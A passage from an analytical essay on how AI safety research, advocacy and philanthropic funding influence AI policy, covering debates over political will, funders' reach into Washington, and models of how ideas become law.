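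Funders also have reasons to be more careful with advocacy than with research, since a bad paper usually wastes only the time spent on it. Bad advocacy can entrench a poor law or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. American tax law also limits how much lobbying charities can do, and donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby. One former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. The true figure could easily be several times higher, since many grants aren't public.

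### Is political will the bottleneck?

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, made a similar case in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Governments and companies already know of many useful measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but have been slow to adopt them. CeSIA's head says this is because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI, and recommends having at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many.

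Like Green-Lowe, CeSIA's head runs an organisation that would benefit from this change, and openly says so. The claim about policymakers is a personal estimate from meetings. CeSIA also produced some data by searching the 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, a United Nations forum on AI governance, for particular terms:

| Term or subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
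| Biological risks | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

Counting exact words can miss people who describe the same danger differently. One reader instead had an AI model check each submission for the idea, and it found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. CeSIA's head conceded that "takeover" was too narrow a search term, but pointed out that losing control of AI doesn't necessarily mean human extinction. CeSIA then reread 64 submissions about AI pursuing its own goals and found only about nine that mentioned extinction, permanent human disempowerment or something similar.

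The 7% figure, though still low, seems more useful for judging what governments are hearing, because someone can give a serious warning about loss of control without predicting extinction.

But the submissions show only what organisations chose to write. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, sent a joint statement to one international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed with an example would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. If such omissions are common, hiring more advocates won't help much unless they are willing to describe what worries them.

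In the US, awareness has grown quickly even with few advocates. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or AI as capable as people, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. Progress in AI may explain much of this growth. But CeSIA's head counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them politically.

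There is little evidence on how much advocates can achieve. In a study of doorstep campaigning, ten-minute conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA's head concludes from this that officials need to hear a message many times from different people, and that funders shouldn't reject a group because another already does the same work. The study could equally suggest that each extra advocate will achieve very little. More encouragingly, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* credits one employee of the campaign group ControlAI with assembling a cross-party group of Canadian MPs and prompting parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

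### The case for waiting

The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that early laws will lock in mistakes. Congress rarely repeals a law completely, so a bad one could last for decades.

Green-Lowe replies that almost any reasonable safety rule would be better than none. He estimated that his organisation's proposal would cost the AI industry about $1 billion a year. Even if each life is worth only $1 million, a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion.

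But this calculation assumes that the law would reduce the risk. If it drove dangerous research into secret government projects, for example, it might increase the risk, and the same enormous numbers would be an argument against it. CeSIA's head thinks the disagreement with Ball is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, but that also seems incomplete. A high risk makes it more urgent to find a law that works, but doesn't show which law would work.

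Raising awareness can also backfire if advocates have nothing specific to ask for. People who become convinced that AI will be extremely powerful may decide to build it first, as OpenAI's founders did. CeSIA's head acknowledges this risk but thinks advocates now have enough concrete requests to make, such as proper enforcement of the EU's Code.

Other critics doubt that researchers have already found the right measures. One reader pointed out that today's safety tests may not work on AI systems that keep learning after release. CeSIA's head answered that companies should adopt the existing measures anyway, partly because incident reports and outside tests would show when those measures stop working.

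Estimates of what political will could achieve are unstable too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. By July 2026 he thought such an agreement would leave the risk at about 19%, which is still a large reduction but nearly triple his earlier figure.

The case for moving people into advocacy is strongest for proposals like DNA screening, which few experts oppose. It is much weaker for a proposal like a licensing system, where researchers still disagree about whether it would do more good than harm.

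### Who pays for the research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did much to build the field. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it gave $55 million to CSET, as recorded in its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It also paid for scholarships and career advice to bring people into AI policy, according to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

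Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023. Some of this money supported new Washington groups that wanted limits on advanced AI or tighter chip controls. Another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, began with its co-founder's own money instead.

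The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives more recent figures for several large funders. These figures cover all AI safety work, including technical research, and may include some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

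Among these four, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 82% to 59%. That would make the field less dependent on one couple's fortune, but much of the new money would come from a foundation tied to an AI company.

Individual research groups can depend heavily on a single funder. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a $2.8 million grant to GovAI in *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. The grant equals nearly a quarter of GovAI's spending that year, and it followed another grant the month before.

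A funder can influence a field without telling anyone what to write. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving preferred experienced researchers at established institutions and generally discouraged new organisations with broad aims. It invited research, training programmes, general support for existing groups and "other projects", but didn't list advocacy as a category. It also told applicants that familiarity with its view of AI risk would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

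### Funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the story for Fortune. Chuck Schumer's three main Senate allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

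Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, denied that donors influence its fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and rejects money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Fellows and the offices that host them choose what to work on. Zwetsloot argued that government needs independent experts so it doesn't have to rely on companies, and said some former employees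 of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and they include many of the people worried about AI. They discussed the Politico story in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post which objected that the story seemed to hint at a shadowy plot. But one commenter thought it was fair to ask whether funders avoid supporting public campaigns for a pause in AI development to protect their influence inside AI companies.

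Cost alone is a poor guide to the fellows' influence. Most earn a base salary of $105,000, so a dozen cost roughly $1.3 million a year in salaries, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow who works in a senator's office every day may have more influence than a lobbyist who visits once a month.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined whether Horizon's fellows had influenced export controls, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had worked in support of the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at BIS. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when asked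 whether the fellow had helped with it. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

### Does funding change conclusions?

Funders clearly influence which questions researchers study, but it is much harder to show that they change the answers. Neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner identifies a research finding or a clause in a bill that a funder changed. Funders can also choose people who already agree with them, so nobody has to change their mind.

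At least one study produced a result that its funder might not have wanted. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices.

Research by AI companies raises the same problem, with a more direct financial interest. OpenAI's 2022 paper for EU officials was lobbying, and it argued for what suited the company. *GPTs are GPTs* had four authors, three of them at OpenAI, but it is less clear what result the company would have wanted. A high estimate of how many jobs its models could affect might impress investors but also alarm legislators.

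Companies also control data and access that researchers can't get elsewhere. Edlich and Slok needed Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and the participants in the laboratory trial used models without their normal safety filters. Researchers who expect to need such help again have a reason to be tactful, even if they take no money from the company. To look for an effect, one could compare studies of the same question by researchers who do and don't depend on AI companies.

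## How ideas moved between the three kinds of research

The eight cases began in different strands, and only five of them have produced a binding rule.

| Case | Began in | Where the ideas went | Years from first statement to binding rule | What changed or got lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race models and scenarios | Macro-strategy | Into a draft treaty, partly by the same researchers | None after 13 | Inspectors would count chips, because they can't measure caution |
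| Computing power | Macro-strategy | Through applied research to export controls and legal thresholds | 4 (2018 to 2022) | A safety measure became mainly a way to stay ahead of China |
| Biological weapons | Applied research | Gave new force to an old recommendation to screen DNA orders | 20 (2006 to 2026) | The rule binds only buyers with federal funding |
| Employment | Applied research | Straight to officials, mostly as statistics | None so far | Profit-sharing for the whole world reappeared as a dividend for Americans |
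| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Policy recommendations | Into law, which then borrowed from companies' safety frameworks | 4 (2021 to 2025) | Outside checks on every system before sale |
| American frontier laws | Policy recommendations | From safety frameworks and a vetoed bill, through an expert report, to state law | About 2 (2023 to 2026) | Liability, audits and the off switch |
| China | Applied research on delivery riders | Through a magazine article to the internet regulator | About 1 (2020 to 2021) | Workers got a clause in a rule mainly about content |
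| Researchers, advocates and funders | No single strand | From funders and officials to research topics | None | Many proposals never got the detail that would make them usable |

These timings depend on where the count starts and ends. Sociologists had surveyed China's delivery riders for years before the magazine article appeared, and the European rules took a fifth year to become enforceable. Either way, agreement among experts doesn't seem to make rules arrive much sooner. Few people oppose screening DNA orders, yet a rule that covers only some buyers took 20 years. The riders' clause took 15 months because the regulator was already preparing a rule that could include it. The proposal to cover general-purpose AI also reached legislators who were already negotiating a bill.

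### The pipeline

In the pipeline, macro-strategy researchers set goals, applied researchers produce findings relevant to them, and others turn the findings into recommendations. If ideas move this way, the strategy should come first, its purpose should stay the same through the later stages, and new findings should change the recommendations.

Research on computing power best fits the sequence from macro-strategy to applied studies to policy. The strategic argument came first, then the map of the chip industry, then the export controls. But the purpose changed along the way, and officials had their own reasons for wanting to control chips.

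In biology, the research findings had little effect on policy. The US government adopted stricter screening rules in 2026 even though the laboratory trial had detected no significant benefit to novices from AI. Economists have written thousands of papers on AI, many of them about jobs, but the main measures meant to help workers displaced by AI are still proposals.

The pipeline better explains what people choose to work on. The Future of Life Institute works on AI largely because of extreme risks, but its proposal for the AI Act left them out. A funder worried about engineered epidemics helped pay for the laboratory trial. Macro-strategy can therefore have a large influence without appearing in any bill, though this also makes that influence hard to test.

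### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account in 1984. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, explains the model and applies it to American AI policy. Kingdon describes three partly independent "streams" of activity:

- **Problems.** People come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve, often because of a dramatic event, a striking statistic or the results of an existing policy.
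- **Proposals.** Loose networks of specialists develop solutions, sometimes years before officials want them. They refine these ideas or drop them according to whether they would work, what they would cost and whether they fit accepted values. Kingdon called this "softening".
- **Politics.** The public mood, interest groups and the make-up of the government determine what officials are willing to consider.

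A policy window is a period when a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions can be brought together. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who put time and effort into promoting a proposal, use the window to attach it to a problem that officials already want to solve. The proposal may be much older than the problem that leads to its adoption.

Mehta and Hopkins found that DNA screening fits this account well. The rule on renting chips also fits it well. Researchers had proposed that rule three years before a spying scandal made the loophole hard to defend.

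The European case also fits. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute and others warned about general-purpose AI in the consultation of August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out. In Uuk's view, the gap in the draft was already known, and ChatGPT made it impossible for politicians to ignore. Uuk works for the institute and so has an interest in this version, but Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, also describes a sudden change. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which is hostile to the Act, he said that ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its draft and created "enormous time pressure".

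The window may have changed what legislators did more than what they thought. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS, summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024 and that ChatGPT had little effect on them. Members already believed that governments could regulate AI and should coordinate to do so. This is consistent with Kingdon, since a window can open without anyone changing their beliefs, but it is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT frightened the Parliament into a new view of AI.

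California is an example of softening. Much of SB 53 was already in the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and the expert report helped identify which parts he could accept. Ideas were filtered in a similar way in the 63 federal strategic documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied, where broad statements about ethics often failed to lead to specific measures. Schiff suggests that privacy did better because officials thought technical fixes were available, while measures against inequality may have clashed with accepted values. Something like this could explain why so many of the surviving ideas in the eight cases are numbers or documents, such as 10^26 operations, 50 nucleotides or a published safety framework.

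In the cases that haven't produced a rule, at least one stream is missing. The treaty on superintelligence has a draft text but little political support. On jobs, there are many proposals and interest from politicians in both parties, but no agreement on what the problem is. For many of the "orphaned" policies, nobody has done the softening, which means getting people used to an idea before it is seriously considered.

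Opportunities to pass a policy can also disappear. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI and creating new agencies to regulate it. R Street, a free-market think tank, reported in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the mood had become less fearful and interest in AI's benefits had grown somewhat. The Center for AI Policy promoted a licensing system throughout this period, so its proposal may have suited Congress when the center opened but no longer did by the time it closed.

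Companies, as well as researchers, can use a policy window. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, also apply Kingdon's model and treat ChatGPT as an event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. The event therefore helped both the people who wanted stricter rules and the companies that would have to follow them.

Kingdon's account fits more of the cases than the pipeline does, but partly because it is so flexible. A window is easy to identify after a law has passed. When Anthropic's Mythos showed unprecedented hacking abilities in April 2026, several proposals for federal rules were ready, but Congress passed none of them before the November elections. A supporter of Kingdon's account can reply that the politics weren't right. If the account can explain both why a law passes and why it doesn't, it is more useful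 for describing how a law came about than for predicting one.

Neither account explains much about the export controls of October 2022. No single dramatic event seems to have prompted them, and the research didn't simply pass from one strand to the next. The director of CSET and one of its chip experts had gone to work for the White House, and they probably took some of the ideas with them.

### An experiment on state legislators

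In the pipeline, officials act on findings. Kingdon's account leaves more room for stories, such as the one about Chinese riders running red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, compared findings and stories in a field experiment. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two themes, technological competition and ethics.

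- **Narrative.** A story, for example about growing competition between the US and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.
- **Expert information.** Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- **Background only.** A short description of the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a narrative. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well.

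The theme made no difference either, and this was true of both parties, according to Schiff and Schiff's summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). States that hadn't yet passed a law on AI engaged much more. So did legislatures with more staff and resources, which suggests that the legislatures that most need outside information may be the hardest to reach by email.

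The experiment shows what gets a legislator's attention, which is only the first step towards a law. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. Some of the clicks may have come from staff rather than legislators. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when state legislators probably received far fewer emails about AI.

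Research outside AI has found mixed results on what happens after that first step. In a national survey, Lee (2022) found that local and state officials of both parties updated their positions when they saw expert evidence. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. This shows that the calculations were sound, but not that officials behave the same way at work. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no effects from lobbying in four field experiments in two state legislatures. A legislator who answers a survey doesn't have to worry about party leaders, donors or other lobbyists, which may explain the difference.

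### What policy documents cite

*How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced the citation pathways between research articles and 9,963 policy documents about AI. The policy document cited the article itself in only about 6% of the pathways. In the other 94%, it cited another policy document that had cited the article. Intergovernmental organisations were often the intermediaries.

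The 94% could mean that most research reaches governments second-hand, through bodies such as the OECD, but it is better evidence that governments read each other's documents than that they absorb the research behind them. A single citation can add many indirect pathways. If a ministry's AI strategy cites ten papers and one OECD report with 200 references, it has ten direct pathways and 200 indirect ones, even if nobody at the ministry has looked at any of the 200.

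In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025), Asatani, Iwata and colleagues studied which scientists intergovernmental organisations cite. These organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62% of those cited, accounted for 30% of the cited work. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the cited scientists accounted for the same share, and they didn't form a tight network of co-authors. AI research therefore seems to have less of an established elite whose work officials automatically turn to.

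For climate modelling, Asatani and colleagues also paired papers by the influential group with papers on nearly identical subjects by other scientists. Policy documents cited 50% of the influential group's papers and 28% of the others. Who wrote a paper may therefore matter a great deal, which would fit the way CSET's ideas seem to have moved with its staff. But the papers could have differed in quality. Some of the influential scientists may also have cited their own research, since more than a third of them had worked on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

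At an earlier stage, outsiders send evidence to officials who are considering a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. They found little sign that companies gained an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information, which earlier researchers had warned could happen. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. The study covers only written comments, and companies have other ways to reach officials.

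About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which reach officials quickly but haven't yet passed peer review. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of these self-citations. Much of the research therefore reached these consultations because the organisation that produced it sent it in.

Political parties also draw on different research. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* describes a study of about 425,000 citations in congressional documents and think-tank reports on all subjects. Only 6.7% of the papers had citations from both Republicans and Democrats. Partisanship can't fully explain the small overlap, because the average paper had only about two citations, and a paper with one citation can't have been cited by both sides.

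All these figures depend on what counts as a policy document. Many studies use Overton, a large index of them. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), Overton includes documents from think tanks and campaign groups as well as from governments. A citation in Overton may therefore be one researcher citing another rather than a government using research.

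### From law back to research

Laws also create research topics, and this is easier to document because researchers usually explain why they chose a question. After laws set compute thresholds, researchers forecast how many models those thresholds would cover. The EU's Code became the main basis for METR's sample safety framework, and GovAI's risk management team based its 2026 plans largely on new rules in California, New York and the EU.

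The AI Act has also created permanent jobs for experts. According to Uuk, the AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 scientists, who can't have ties to AI providers, advises it on how to test and classify models. The panel can also warn the office about new systemic risks. Researchers can therefore reach a regulator without waiting for a policy window.

Demand from governments may draw researchers away from questions that no official is asking, which would help explain why GovAI now does so little of the work in Dafoe's agenda.

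Applied findings have changed strategic views less often. The clearest example is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. The laboratory trial in biology slightly lowered most forecasters' estimates of the risk of an epidemic. In both cases, forecasters had already given a number that new evidence could contradict. Nobody has measured the enmity between rivals in the race model, so it is much harder to show that the model is wrong.

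Findings can also fail to change anyone's strategy, as seems to have happened with Ding's testimony to the US-China commission.

### How to show that research had an influence

Influence is hard to establish, partly because the people who know most about it have reasons to misjudge it. Research groups need to show their funders results, while officials may prefer to present a decision as their own. A rule that matches what researchers wanted doesn't prove they influenced it, because the government might have adopted it anyway. Tran and colleagues cite a similar warning from Carpenter that a rule which suits an industry doesn't by itself prove that the industry captured the regulator.

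Official citations can also overstate a work's influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. Similarly, the EU's Code names RAND's report on model theft but doesn't require companies to follow it.

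Matching wording is better evidence, especially if it is unusual. For example, China's internet regulator very probably took the term "deep synthesis" from Tencent, whose research institute had already proposed it. A shared idea, such as the Code's protection for people who test AI models, is weaker evidence because it could have come from several places.

Dated drafts show whether a provision appeared before or after the research that supposedly inspired it. In California, Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53 a few weeks after the expert report came out. The European drafts show that people had thought of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. But dates can rule out an explanation more easily than they can prove one, since many people may have been pressing for the same change at the same time.

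Testimony from officials and their advisers can supply the missing connection, as it did for the riders' clause in China. Such testimony is most convincing when people with different interests agree. Uuk defends the AI Act and Mazzini criticises parts of it, but both say that ChatGPT changed the negotiations, so that claim is more credible than either one's judgement of the result.

In the strongest case, a distinctive provision would be missing from one draft, appear in a research paper and then in the next draft, and the drafter would confirm where it came from. None of the eight cases has such a complete public record. The riders' clause probably comes closest, but the advisers who spoke to Sheehan credited the public outcry, which owed at least as much to the magazine article as to the surveys behind it. Private memos and phone calls leave no public record, so some of the most influential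 work may be impossible to trace.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what would have happened without the paper, since someone else might have made the same proposal a month later. A think tank could help show this with an experiment, offering a drafted clause to a random half of the state legislators who work on AI and comparing the bills each half introduces. The experiment would need many legislators and several years, because most legislators introduce few bills on AI and the two halves would talk to each other.
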